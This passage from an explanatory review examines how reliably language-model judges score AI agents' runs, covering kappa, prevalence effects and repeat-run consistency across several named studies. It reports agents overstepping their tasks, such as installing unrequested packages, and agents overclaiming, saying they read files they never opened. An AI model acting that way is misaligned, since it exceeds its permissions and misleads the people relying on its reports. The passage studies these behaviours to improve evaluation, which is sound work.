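Much of this leniency comes from the rule for combining the steps. Suppose a judge wrongly passes an unmet criterion on 2% of steps, independently. Over 34 steps, the average run for this agent, the probability of at least one wrong pass is 1 − 0.98^34, or about 50%. Real errors are not independent, since a misleading screen may stay open for several steps, but the rule will still push scores up because any step can pass a criterion and no later step can withdraw the pass.

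Under the rule, a criterion also stays satisfied if the agent later undoes its work, for example by adding the right item to a basket and then removing it. The prompts may contribute too. The step-by-step judge receives the agent's reasoning at each step, while the whole-run prompt includes only actions, screenshots and the final answer. If the agent writes that it has sent a message, a judge with only one screenshot to check this against might believe it.

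The whole-run judge's kappa of 0.77 has no human baseline, because only one of the four annotators labeled each run. The judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.92, with 26 to 47 runs per annotator. Kappa was lower on runs by two other agents, at 0.49 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 for GPT-5.4 Mini, with 32 runs each. An agent that fails in different ways from Opus may be harder to judge.

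A larger model did not make a better judge. When Jang and colleagues gave the 128 runs to the full GPT-5.4, its kappa was 0.51, the lowest of six models. It wrongly passed one run and wrongly failed 27. The error counts imply that people passed 52 runs, so this judge rejected more than half of the successes. (One table in the study puts the human pass rate at 35.2%, but the error counts for both judges imply 40.6%.)

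### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges can have similar kappas and err in opposite directions, as *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows. The benchmark tests agents that must read information from images and act on it with software tools, while a second language model plays the user. The judge receives the conversation, the tool calls with their results and all the images. It passes a run only if the run meets five criteria covering task completion, instructions, tool use, side effects and factual accuracy.

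Three experts independently labelled 100 runs, 20 from each of five agent configurations. They used the same prompts and completion criteria as the judges and did not know the judges' verdicts. The mean kappa between pairs of experts was 0.78. Ma and colleagues compared four judges with the experts' majority label, which was "pass" for 44 runs and "fail" for 56. In the table, the false pass rate is the share of the 56 failures that a judge passed, and the false fail rate is the share of the 44 successes that it failed.

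| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | False pass rate | False fail rate | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 17.9% | 6.8% | 51 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.71 | 3.6% | 27.3% | 34 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 16.1% | 15.9% | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 3.6% | 40.9% | 28 |

Qwen and Claude differ by only one run in raw agreement, but the number of runs they pass differs by 17. Ma and colleagues chose Claude as their main judge because they preferred underestimating the agents to overestimating them. They describe all four kappas as "substantial", although one of them, 0.58, is only "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

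They also call Claude's kappa close to the human ceiling of 0.78, but that figure measures agreement between individual experts, while Claude's measures agreement with the experts' majority label. The experts' pairwise raw agreement of 89.3% means that all three agreed on 84 runs and split two to one on 16. The average expert therefore matched the majority on about 95% of runs, compared with 86% for Claude. The experts' figure is slightly inflated because each expert's own label counted towards the majority.

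The strictness of the judge affects the benchmark's main finding, that even the best agent completes fewer than half of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Opus has a success rate of 48.8% according to the Claude judge. If that judge makes the same errors on the whole benchmark as it did in the human study, and t is the true success rate, then

0.488 = 0.727t + 0.036(1 − t)

which gives t = 0.65. The false fail rate rests on only 44 runs, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 42%, but even at 16% the corrected success rate is 56%. The judge's errors may differ from agent to agent, so neither number is a good estimate for Opus. Ma and colleagues do call their success rates a lower bound. Their two alternative judges put Opus at 53.5% and 58.5%, both above half.

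Three judges ranked ten agents almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, but agreed less on the agents' success rates. Qwen appeared to favour agents from its own family. Its verdicts gave Qwen agents success rates that were on average 6.8 percentage points higher than Gemini's verdicts did, compared with 1.3 points higher for other agents.

### When one verdict is rare

MM-ToolSandBox also has a judge that checks whether the simulated user gave the agent the right information and wrote like a person. One annotator labelled the same 100 runs and found the simulated user's behaviour acceptable in 90.

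| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 73 | 17 |
| Person fails | 6 | 4 |

Raw agreement is 77%, but kappa is only 0.142, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the rarity of failures. Kappa tends to fall when one label is much more common than the other, even if the judge is no worse at recognizing either. This is called the prevalence effect.

The effect is easiest to see by splitting kappa into two parts. Let s be the share of runs that people pass, f the judge's false pass rate and g its false fail rate. The agreement in excess of chance is

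p_o − p_e = 2s(1 − s)(1 − f − g)

and because 1 − p_e is the sum of this excess and the share of items in disagreement, kappa can be written as

kappa = excess / (excess + disagreement)

The factor 2s(1 − s) is 0.50 when people pass half the runs, 0.18 when they pass 90%, and 0.04 when they pass 98%, so the excess shrinks as failures become rare. Disagreement does not shrink with it, because the judge still fails some of the many good runs. For the user judge, the excess is 0.18 × (1 − 0.60 − 0.189) = 0.038 and disagreement is 0.23, which gives a kappa of 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.23) = 0.14.

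The same formula gives the kappa a judge would have if its two error rates stayed fixed and only the mix of runs changed. The table lists these values for the user judge and for Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge of agents.

| Share of runs that people pass | Kappa, judge of agents | Kappa, judge of users |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 98% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The kappa of the judge of agents would halve on a sample with 90% passes, even if the judge could still tell good runs from bad ones equally well. The judge of users would have a kappa of only 0.21 even on a balanced sample, so the rarity of failures is a minor reason for its low score. It missed six of the ten failures and objected to 17 acceptable users. Some of those objections may reflect a difference in standards, since the annotator accepted mild unnaturalness.

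The formula also shows that rarity alone cannot make kappa negative. The excess falls below zero only if f + g is greater than 1, meaning the judge passes a larger share of bad runs than of good ones. This can easily happen by chance in a sample with very few bad runs.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that overstep their task, for example by installing packages nobody asked for. LLM judges read the agents' logs and look for four kinds of misbehaviour. Three annotators labelled 200 runs, and the researchers compared each judge with the majority label. Each cell in the table gives raw agreement and then kappa.

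| Misbehaviour | Gemini-3-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading too few files, or unnecessary ones | 96.5%, 0.85 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 85.0%, −0.01 |
| Not following the instructions | 72.0%, 0.37 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 70.5%, −0.03 |
| Changing the software environment unnecessarily | 92.5%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 74.0%, −0.01 |
| Using excessive resources | 93.5%, −0.02 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

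Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappas mainly to prevalence, since agents seldom change the environment or exhaust its resources. For those two rows, that is a fair reason not to read much into kappa, but it also makes the high raw agreement weak evidence. Claude's 98% agreement on environment changes means it disagreed with the annotators on four of 200 runs. If they had flagged even one run in common, kappa would have been about 0.3, so the reported −0.01 means they never flagged the same run.

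If all these figures come from the same 200 runs, only one set of counts fits the environment row. The annotators flagged one run, while Claude flagged three, Gemini 14 and DeepSeek 51, and none of the judges flagged the annotators' run. One positive case is too few to show whether a judge can detect such violations, but all 14 of Gemini's flags were false according to the annotators. Gemini also produced the benchmark's published rates, including the finding that one agent damaged the integrity of its environment in 53% of runs on one group of tasks. That figure needs to be checked against human labels on the runs Gemini flagged.

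Prevalence is a weaker explanation in the first two rows. On file reading, Gemini's kappa of 0.85 shows that the sample had enough cases of both kinds for a good judge to score well. Claude's 85% agreement is about what a judge would get by giving every run the more common label. On instruction following, Gemini's figures imply chance agreement of about 0.56, so neither label can have been very rare. Do and colleagues suggest that this criterion is hard because the judge must follow everything the agent did through a long log.

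The most useful addition to such results would be the full table of counts, which Ma and colleagues give for the user judge. Readers can use it to calculate the false pass and false fail rates, which show what kind of mistake to expect. Balanced accuracy combines these rates into one number that does not depend on the mix of good and bad runs, by averaging the share of good runs that the judge passes and the share of bad runs that it fails. A judge that passes everything scores 50%. Claude scores 85% as a judge of agents, and the user judge scores 61%.

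Balanced accuracy can look acceptable even when most of a judge's warnings are false. In the study by Lù and colleagues, one version of a GPT-4o mini judge caught 76% of the runs with side effects, but only 7% of its warnings were correct, or about 13 false warnings for each real one. Rates based on small counts also need a confidence interval. The judge of users caught four of ten failures, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 17% to 69%. Labelling more randomly chosen runs would narrow that range slowly, since only one in ten is a failure.

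### Why some kappas are near 0.9

iPrefBench reports much higher agreement than the other studies, in nearly the same setting as iOSWorld. Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, took over iOSWorld's simulated phone, its 26 apps and its fictional user, and wrote 130 tasks that leave out details the agent needs. Asked to book the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow, for instance, the agent should find the restaurant in the user's history but ask about the time and the number of guests. Claude Sonnet 5 judges every criterion from the full trajectory, and a task succeeds only if all its criteria are met.

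On 100 runs, the judge in iPrefBench agreed with human labels on 95.7% of criteria (kappa 0.89) and 97.0% of verdicts on task success (kappa 0.94). The corresponding kappas in iOSWorld were 0.69 and 0.77. The judge in iOSWorld disagreed with people more often, on 14% of criteria compared with 4% in iPrefBench. A different mix of labels can't explain the gap in kappa, because chance agreement on single criteria was similar in both studies, at about 0.61 in iPrefBench and 0.56 in iOSWorld.

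One reason is probably that Ning and colleagues give their judge reference notes, which contain a profile of the user and the intended value of every detail the agent had to ask about. A judge given the right values can easily check that a booking is for four people at 7:30. iOSWorld's judge has only the task and its rubric, and may have to work out the user's most common route from the screenshots. As with the reference answers in LiveMCP-101, high agreement on whether a run matches the notes doesn't show that the notes are right.

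Narrow criteria also help judges agree with people. In iOSWorld, the judge made no errors on 29 criteria about taps and swipes, but disagreed with people on about 15% of criteria about meaning, such as the content of a report. iPrefBench separates whether the agent made a booking from whether it chose the right restaurant, time and party size, so each criterion leaves little to interpret.

The tasks may also give the judge fewer borderline results than ordinary use would. Where possible, their designers sensibly chose intended values that differ from the app's defaults, so an agent that never asks is likely to make a visibly wrong booking.

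A run succeeds only if it meets every criterion, which further raises agreement on task success. With about five criteria per task, 100 runs contain roughly 500 criteria, so an error rate of 4.3% amounts to about 21 disagreements, but only three of the 100 task verdicts differed. Most of the other disagreements presumably occurred in runs that failed for some other reason, so they did not change the verdict. As agents improve and fewer runs fail on several criteria at once, the same error rate would change more verdicts.

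Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that Claude Sonnet 5 is a better judge than GPT-5.4 Mini. Claude Sonnet 5 was not among the six models tried on iOSWorld, none of which exceeded 0.79. Having it judge iOSWorld's 128 labelled runs, with and without reference notes, would separate the effect of the model from that of the notes.

### Verdicts without sight of the outcome

A judge can also agree with people fairly often without the evidence its verdict should depend on. Lù and colleagues tested this by removing the final page from their GPT-4o mini judge's input, leaving the agent's actions and stated reasoning.

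| What the judge received about the final page | Precision on success | Recall on success | Recall on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text version and screenshot | 62.1% | 81.7% | 16.8% |
| Text version only | 61.5% | 86.1% | 46.4% |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% | 18.5% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 59.1% |

Without the page, the judge missed more successes, but its pass verdicts were almost as reliable. It also detected repetition more often, perhaps because the page had drawn attention away from the list of actions.

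An agent's actions are evidence of whether it succeeded, so a judge that relies on them isn't necessarily guessing. But agents that finish a task usually say so, and a judge that believes them will be right whenever they are. Runs in which an agent reports success after its last action silently failed would show which the judge relies on. A judge that relies on the agent's account will pass such runs, but a random sample may contain too few of them for the error to affect kappa much. Ma and colleagues tell their judge to trust tool output and the database state, but not the agent's claims. Testing that instruction would require runs in which the claims conflict with the other evidence.

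## Trajectory judges run several times on the same traces

Few studies of agent judges measure self-agreement. The most detailed is *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, from Stanford University and the data company Snowflake. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) built separate judges for different aspects of an agent's work, compared their scores with people's, and ran the same judges repeatedly on the same traces (the logs that record an agent's trajectory).

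### One judge for each aspect

GPA stands for goal, plan and action. The framework divides an agent's work into seven aspects:

- goal fulfilment: whether the outcome satisfies the user
- plan quality: whether the plan was a good one, given the tools available
- plan adherence: whether the agent did what it had planned
- tool selection: whether it chose the right tool for each step
- tool calling: whether it gave the tools valid inputs and read their outputs correctly
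- logical consistency: whether each step follows from what the agent already knew and had been told to do
- execution efficiency: whether it avoided repeated or wasted steps

Jia and colleagues report no agreement figures for goal fulfilment, the only aspect that concerns the result. The other six are all trajectory evaluation.

The main test used 117 traces of a research agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. In this agent, a manager agent writes a plan and hands parts of it to a search agent, which makes its own plans. Jia and colleagues put 58 traces in a development set, which supplied examples for the judges' prompts, and kept 59 for testing. Three people graded every trace on all six aspects. The judge was Claude 4 Sonnet, which had a separate prompt for each aspect and gave scores from 0 to 3.

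To test self-agreement, they ran each judge five times on the test traces, although a passage about another dataset implies ten runs. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, treating each run as a separate rater. The table shows the results alongside two measures of agreement with human raters.

| Aspect | Self-agreement (alpha), test set | Kappa with people, test set | Kappa with people, development set | Match with people on a three-point scale, test set |
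|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution efficiency | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 35.6% |
| Tool selection | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 86.8% |
| Tool calling | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 72.5% |
| Plan adherence | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 86.4% |
| Logical consistency | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 88.1% |
| Plan quality | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 69.5% |

The six alphas average 0.82, although Jia and colleagues give 0.77 in their introduction. Four judges have alphas above 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement.

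On the test set, the two judges with the lowest self-agreement also had the lowest kappas with human raters. The correlation between the first two columns of figures is 0.87, but it is based on only six points. The pattern is weaker with the development kappas, where plan quality rises to fourth. The test kappas are the better comparison because they cover the same traces as the reruns, and none of those traces were used as examples in the prompts.

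Like kappa, alpha can be low just because the rated items are similar. The average standard deviation between runs shows more directly how much a judge's scores change. It was 0.171 for plan quality, twice as high as for any other aspect, so that judge really was unsteady. It was 0.079 for logical consistency, slightly lower than the 0.082 for plan adherence, even though plan adherence had the higher alpha. The logical-consistency judge was probably about as steady as the plan-adherence judge, but its scores differed less from trace to trace. The logical-consistency alpha also covers only 46 of the 59 traces, and would be too high if the missing ones were the hardest to judge.

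The judges' explanations also changed between runs. Jia and colleagues compared the explanations' meaning and found that it varied more for plan quality and logical consistency than for efficiency. This suggests that an inconsistent judge finds different faults each time, rather than only scoring the same faults differently.

The human baseline is hard to interpret. Jia and colleagues report agreement among annotators of 0.70 on the development set and 0.67 on the test set, but they don't name the coefficient. The average alpha between judge and humans was 0.73 and 0.67 on the same sets. If these figures are comparable, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Jia and colleagues give no human baseline for individual aspects, so the low kappa for plan quality could mean that the judge was poor or that people also disagree about plan quality.

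### The steadiest judge and its disagreements with people

The efficiency judge had the highest self-agreement, but it matched the human score on only 21 of the 59 test traces, though it was within one point on 56. Jia and colleagues suggest that it sometimes deducts points for errors that have little to do with efficiency, and so scores lower than people do. More runs would not remove such a consistent error. Norman and colleagues named their paper *Reliability without Validity* after this problem.

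The efficiency judge has a kappa of 0.76 but a match rate of only 35.6%. Plain kappa can't be higher than raw agreement on the same labels, because correcting for chance never raises it, so the two figures must have been calculated differently. The kappa may be weighted, or it may measure only whether the judge and the annotators agreed that a trace had any fault at all. If so, they would mostly agree on which traces were inefficient but disagree about how many points to take off. Jia and colleagues don't state which version of kappa they used, so it is safer to read the two columns together than to rely on either alone.

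In a smaller test, Jia and colleagues ran the efficiency and logical-consistency judges ten times each on 17 traces from Snowflake's own data-analysis agent. The efficiency judge agreed with itself less than it had on the research agent, with an alpha of 0.81, but it agreed with people more, matching them on 15 of the 17 traces. The logical-consistency judge had an alpha of 0.66 and matched people on 13. Seventeen traces are too few for precise estimates, and the prompts had been adapted to the new agent, but the efficiency judge's rise from 36% to 88% agreement with people is too large to be due to chance, and its self-agreement did not predict that rise.

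### Evolving a prompt for consistency

Jia and colleagues also tried to make the judges steadier by rewriting their prompts automatically. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source program that improves a piece of text or code by trial and selection. It works as follows:

1. A language model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a variant of the judge's scoring rubric.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet uses the variant to score 15 traces, five times each.
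3. The program calculates a fitness value, which is higher when the five scores for a trace are close together.
4. It keeps the fitter variants and bases new ones on them, for 50 rounds.

If fitness depended only on low variance, the best rubric would be "give every trace a 2". To prevent this, the fitness function also compares each trace's average score with a reference score:

fitness = average over traces of [1 / (1 + s)] × penalty

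Here s is the standard deviation of the five scores. The penalty factor is 1 if their mean is within 0.2 of the reference, falls steadily as the gap grows, and is 0.5 for gaps of 0.5 or more.

The reference, which Jia and colleagues call "ground truth", is the average of ten earlier runs of the same judge with its original prompt, and it includes no human scores. If the original judge was too harsh, a variant that corrected this would lose fitness because its scores would move away from the reference.

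The function also rewards some variants whose scores drift from the reference. With the original standard deviation for plan quality, 0.171, and no gap from the reference, a trace contributes 1/1.171, or 0.85. If a variant gives the same score all five times and that score is 0.25 away from the reference, the trace contributes 0.92. The program would select the second variant whether the drift moved its scores closer to human scores or further away.

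The judge's scores must have varied between runs even though it ran at temperature 0 during this process, because otherwise there would have been no variance to reduce. Jia and colleagues describe these settings for traces from a coding agent, which writes no explicit plans, so the settings may have differed for plan quality.

Alpha for plan quality rose from 0.628 to 0.814. The original rubric described scores of 3 and 0 but gave the "middle scores" one shared description, so it didn't distinguish a 1 from a 2. The evolved rubric uses decimal scores tied to particular faults. For example, a plan with one step that could be clearer gets 2.7 to 2.9, and one that leaves out one or two important steps gets 1.1 to 1.3. A trace with no plan gets 0.

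These changes could well make the judge more accurate too. A judge that has to check for named faults may miss fewer of them. Reducing random variation also raises the limit on how closely the judge can agree with people.

But some of the new instructions would make scores steadier without making them more accurate. One has the judge choose the lower range whenever it is uncertain between two. Suppose people give a plan a 2, and the original judge gives it 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 in five runs, matching people three times. If the new rule leads the judge to give a 1 every time, it agrees with itself perfectly but never matches people. The penalty factor discourages a shift this large, but it doesn't apply to shifts of up to 0.2.

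Another risk is that an evolved rubric fits its sample traces too closely. Under the evolved rubric for tool calling, the judge counts faults by severity and converts the counts into a score, which should help with consistency. But the rubric also contains rules about "character iteration" and wrong separators when an agent analyses a code repository. These look like faults from the sample traces, and the rules would be of little use for judging an agent that books travel.

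Jia and colleagues do not report how well the evolved prompts agree with people, so we don't know whether the steadier plan-quality judge matches human ratings better or worse than the original. Checking this would have required only new judge runs, since the three annotators had already graded all 117 research traces. It would be best to use traces that weren't used to evolve the prompts, because when a program picks the steadiest of many variants on 15 traces, part of the winner's advantage is usually luck.

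They did use human annotations to test prompts from a different optimizer, GEPA, which was used to make the judge catch more errors. For plan quality, the share of annotated errors that the judge caught rose from 52.4% to 76.2%. Another language model decided whether the judge had caught each error. This shows that rewriting prompts automatically can improve a judge when the target comes from human annotations, but it isn't evidence about prompts evolved for low variance.

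### Eight verdicts on each of 774 agent reports

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steadier judge in a study of agents that claim to have done more than they did. The researchers asked 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files and report how they had done it. A program then checked the transcript to see which files the agent had opened. It counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file had reached the agent.

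In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent had left at least one file unopened. For these runs, Claude Opus 4.8 chose one of three labels:

- admission: the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete
- omission: it did not mention the gap, but did not claim to have read everything
- overclaim: it said it had read files that it had not opened

The judge received the agent's final report and the program's list of opened and unopened files, but not the transcript. The list gave it the relevant part of the trajectory as established fact, so it only had to compare the report with the list.

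Smyth and colleagues had the judge label each of the 774 runs eight times from identical input. All eight verdicts agreed on 705 runs (91.1%). A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, a flip rate of 2.3%.

The flip rate can be roughly converted to alpha, the measure used for the GPA judges. It implies that the 69 disputed runs averaged about two dissenting verdicts out of eight. If each split six to two, then across all runs, two verdicts on the same run agreed about 96% of the time. Chance agreement, based on how often the judge used each label, is about 39%. This gives an alpha of about 0.94, close to the efficiency judge's.

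The average flip rate combines two very different groups of runs. The judge never changed its verdict on 705 runs, but on the other 69, about a quarter of its verdicts differed from the majority. Knowing which group a run belongs to would help someone who needs the label for that particular run, for instance to decide whether to trust a security review.

In 43 of the 69 disputed runs, the verdicts split between overclaim and omission. Smyth and colleagues' examples show why this boundary is difficult. One agent clearly overclaimed when it wrote that it had read all 221 modules and that this was "not a sample", since it had left 46 unopened. Another wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. The judge labelled this second case an omission, although many readers would take the sentence to mean that the agent had read everything.

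The study's main result doesn't depend on this distinction, because it combines overclaims and omissions as "misleading". If the 43 runs split only between those two labels, combining the labels raises the share of unanimous runs to 748 of 774, or 96.6%. The main text reports that 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. When Smyth and colleagues repeatedly drew one of the eight verdicts for each run at random, the average share was 81.1%, with a 95% interval from 80.5% to 81.7%.

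That interval covers only the judge's random variation, and would be just as narrow if the judge misread a certain kind of sentence every time. Smyth and colleagues report no human labels for these runs, so there is no human agreement figure to compare with the 97.7%. They looked for clear examples of each label in each of the five review tasks, but printed none for three combinations of label and task because no run was clear enough for a reader to accept the label on sight. People might therefore disagree about some of the runs that the judge labeled the same way every time.

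### Weaker repeatability in SkillLearnBench

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu et al., 2026) tested how well language models write "skills", documents that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of task. GPT-5-mini judged both the skills and the trajectories of agents that used them. To check the judge's reliability, the researchers ran it twice on the skills for three of the benchmark's 20 tasks.

The judge scored each document on four criteria for whether an agent could carry it out, such as completeness and the precision of its instructions, and on six criteria for safety, such as privacy. Zhong and colleagues averaged each group of scores and compared the averages from the two runs.

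| Task | Executability, rank correlation | Executability, mean difference | Safety, rank correlation | Safety, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in court forms | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Visualizing stock data | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Earthquake calculation | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

A rank correlation of 1 means both runs put the documents in the same order. The mean difference is the average of the absolute differences, presumably in points on the judge's five-point scale.

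Safety had the lower rank correlation but also the smaller differences in points. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to scores near the maximum. Average safety scores in the benchmark are about 94 out of 100, so a difference of a tenth of a point can move a document past many others. The judge is consistent enough to show that nearly all the documents are safe by its standards, but not to rank them by safety. The overall correlation of 0.61 slightly overstates its consistency, because pooling the tasks adds differences between tasks, which are easier to reproduce. Within each task, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.55.

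Individual scores were probably less repeatable than these averages, because averaging four or six scores cancels some of the noise. The rerun also left out the trajectory scores. In a separate test, Zhong and colleagues ran the agent three times on one version of each task, and trajectory scores had a standard deviation of about 10 points out of 100. That variation may come from both the agent and the judge. The four skill-writing methods differ by less than one point in average trajectory score, so there is little reason to prefer one based on that score.

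### What makes a judge steady

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing their headline figures reveals little about causes. Comparisons within each study are more useful.

The clearest evidence is that a judge's consistency depends on the criterion it scores. The six GPA judges used the same model, the same four-point scale and mostly the same traces, yet alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.93. Vague definitions of the middle scores can't explain the range, because all six original rubrics had them. A better explanation is that the judges need different kinds of evidence. A judge can find a repeated tool call by reading the log carefully, but to assess a plan it has to imagine how well the plan would have worked, while following an instruction to ignore what happened when the agent carried it out.

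More precise descriptions of the scores also seem to help. The evolved rubric for plan quality raised alpha by 0.19 with the same model. But it also replaced whole numbers with decimals, so a judge's scores for the same trace could now differ by 0.1 between runs where the smallest difference used to be a full point. Some of the gain may come from this finer scale.

Merging categories reduces disagreement if the judge confuses them with each other. In the overclaiming study, merging two of the three labels would eliminate the disagreement in more than half of the disputed runs, but the combined label would no longer distinguish a false statement from a missing one.

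It probably also helps to give the judge established facts. Smyth and colleagues used a program to find out which files the agent had opened, and gave the judge a short report to interpret. The GPA judges had to find the relevant events themselves, in traces so long that Jia and colleagues first removed repeated messages to make them fit. No one has tested the overclaiming judge on full transcripts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

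The effect of the model on steadiness is also unknown. The steadiest results came from Claude models set to reason at length and the least steady from the smaller GPT-5-mini, but these models judged different material. Jia and colleagues tried four models on the same 17 Snowflake traces. For logical consistency, Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with people on 13 traces and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only five. However, they published repeat-run figures only for Claude 4 Sonnet, so their results don't show which model was steadier.

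## Three open models rating the same texts three times

Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the self-agreement of three different models on the same material. The judges read summaries and chat answers, not agents' logs, so this is all result evaluation. All three models have downloadable weights, and the researchers ran them on their own machines:

- Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta
- a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, which is a Qwen model trained on the outputs of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1
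- Qwen3-32B, from Alibaba

Each judge rated every item three times with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. In early tests, adding more runs, up to ten, made no real difference to self-agreement.

### Self-agreement on summaries and conversations

The simplest task came from SummaC, a collection of six datasets with 5,212 test summaries. The judge reads an article and a summary, and labels the summary as factually consistent or inconsistent with the article. The second task used the 761 MT-Bench items on which at least two people had voted. The judge compares two conversations and picks the better one or calls a tie.

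| Judge | Alpha between runs, SummaC | Summaries with a split verdict, SummaC (estimate) | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 51% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 0.63 | 28% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 16% | 0.56 |

The estimates in the third column assume that each judge used the two labels equally often, so two runs would disagree on half the summaries by chance. Under that assumption, an alpha of 0.33 means that two runs disagree on 34% of the summaries. When three runs split on a two-way label, they split two to one, so two of the three pairs of runs disagree. The share of summaries with a split verdict is therefore 1.5 times 34%, or 51%. If the runs picked labels by coin toss, they would split on 75%. If a judge used one label much more than the other, its true share is lower than the estimate.

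On MT-Bench, Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. Its flip rate was therefore at least 13%, compared with 2.3% for the judge of overclaiming in the study by Smyth and colleagues.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that self-agreement improves with newer and larger models. Their data fit "newer" better than "larger", since Llama was by far the least consistent but has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B. The DeepSeek and Qwen models also differ from Llama in that they were trained to reason at length before they answer. Prompting Llama to think step by step left its alpha on SummaC at 0.32. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt didn't help any of the judges either.

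Llama's consistency varies by task. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had the same model score answers from the BIGGEN-Bench benchmark five times each, on a scale from 1 to 5. With written criteria and a reference answer in the prompt, Llama's alpha between runs was 0.81, and GPT-4o's was 0.91. Without either aid, Llama's alpha was still 0.76. The clearer prompt therefore explains only a small part of why Llama's alpha was so much higher here than on SummaC. The rest could come from a wider range of quality among the answers, which raises alpha.

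Yamauchi and colleagues also show that a judge's agreement with itself can be a poor guide to its agreement with people. When they removed only the criteria, Llama's alpha between runs stayed at 0.81, but its correlation with human scores fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

### Why fluency was the worst criterion

SummEval is a set of news summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria: coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (factual accuracy), fluency (the language of each sentence) and relevance (whether the summary keeps the important points). Haldar and Hockenmaier had their judges score each criterion in a separate prompt.

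DeepSeek and Qwen agreed with themselves well on coherence and consistency, but very poorly on fluency. Fluency was the only criterion on which Llama agreed with itself more than the other two did. Agreement with the experts followed a similar pattern. The highest alpha was 0.73, on consistency, and some judges had a negative alpha on fluency.

The experts did not have this problem with fluency. Their alpha with one another was 0.59, compared with 0.80 on consistency and 0.40 on relevance, so the criterion is clear enough for trained people, at least, to reach some agreement.

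One explanation is that the summaries hardly differ in fluency. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) gives this explanation for similar results with four other judges on part of SummEval. A lack of variation can by itself greatly lower alpha between runs. Suppose a judge gives one summary in five a 4 in some runs and a 5 in others, and never changes its score on the rest. If the rest are spread evenly from 1 to 5, alpha with squared distances is 0.98. If they all get a 5, alpha is 0.44, even though the judge changes its scores just as often.

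But a narrow range cannot fully explain Gupta and Kumar's results. For each judge's score, they calculated the set of scores that should include the human score at least 90% of the time. On fluency, this set contained an average of 4.9 of the five possible scores, so the judge's score ruled out almost none of them. If the summaries had all been fluent and the judges had recognized this, judges and people would both have given high scores and the sets would have been small. Sets this wide mean the judges' scores often differed from the human scores by two or more points.

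*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study that tested two other models on SummEval, suggests a reason. The models' alphas with the experts were −0.42 (Gemma 3) and −0.11 (Qwen 3.5) on fluency, but between 0.48 and 0.64 on the other three criteria. Haldar and colleagues point out that all the summaries are in lower case, while their rubric asked for text without formatting problems. A judge might take points off every summary for this, which the experts evidently did not. The prompt in the original study asked about spelling and punctuation, so it may have had the same effect. A judge could also treat the missing capitals differently in each run, which would explain the low self-agreement.

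A judge can get a negative alpha just by scoring every summary too low, even if it ranks the summaries in the same order as the experts. Suppose the experts give 90% of summaries a 5 and the rest a 4, and the judge scores each one a point lower. Alpha with squared distances is then −0.47. A negative alpha on fluency therefore doesn't show that a judge prefers badly written summaries.

Haldar and colleagues also found evidence that the judges could distinguish good language from bad. They trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict the experts' ratings from a judge's internal activity just before it gave its score. On summaries held back for testing, the probes' alphas with the experts on fluency were between 0.42 and 0.60. Probes fitted to the judge's output agreed with the experts more than the judge's own scores did, but less than probes fitted to its internal activity.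 The problem therefore seems to be partly how the judge uses the scale and partly that some of the information in its internal activity doesn't reach the score.

Crowd workers have a similar problem, with an alpha of −0.39 against the experts on fluency. Two summaries of the same article in the original paper, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), show why. The experts gave a clean summary about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover an average of 5.0 for fluency, while the crowd gave it 3.4. The other summary, which contains the words "camera camera camera", got 1.7 from the experts and 2.8 from the crowd. The crowd ranked the two summaries in the same order as the experts but kept both scores near the middle.

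### Agreement with people on MT-Bench

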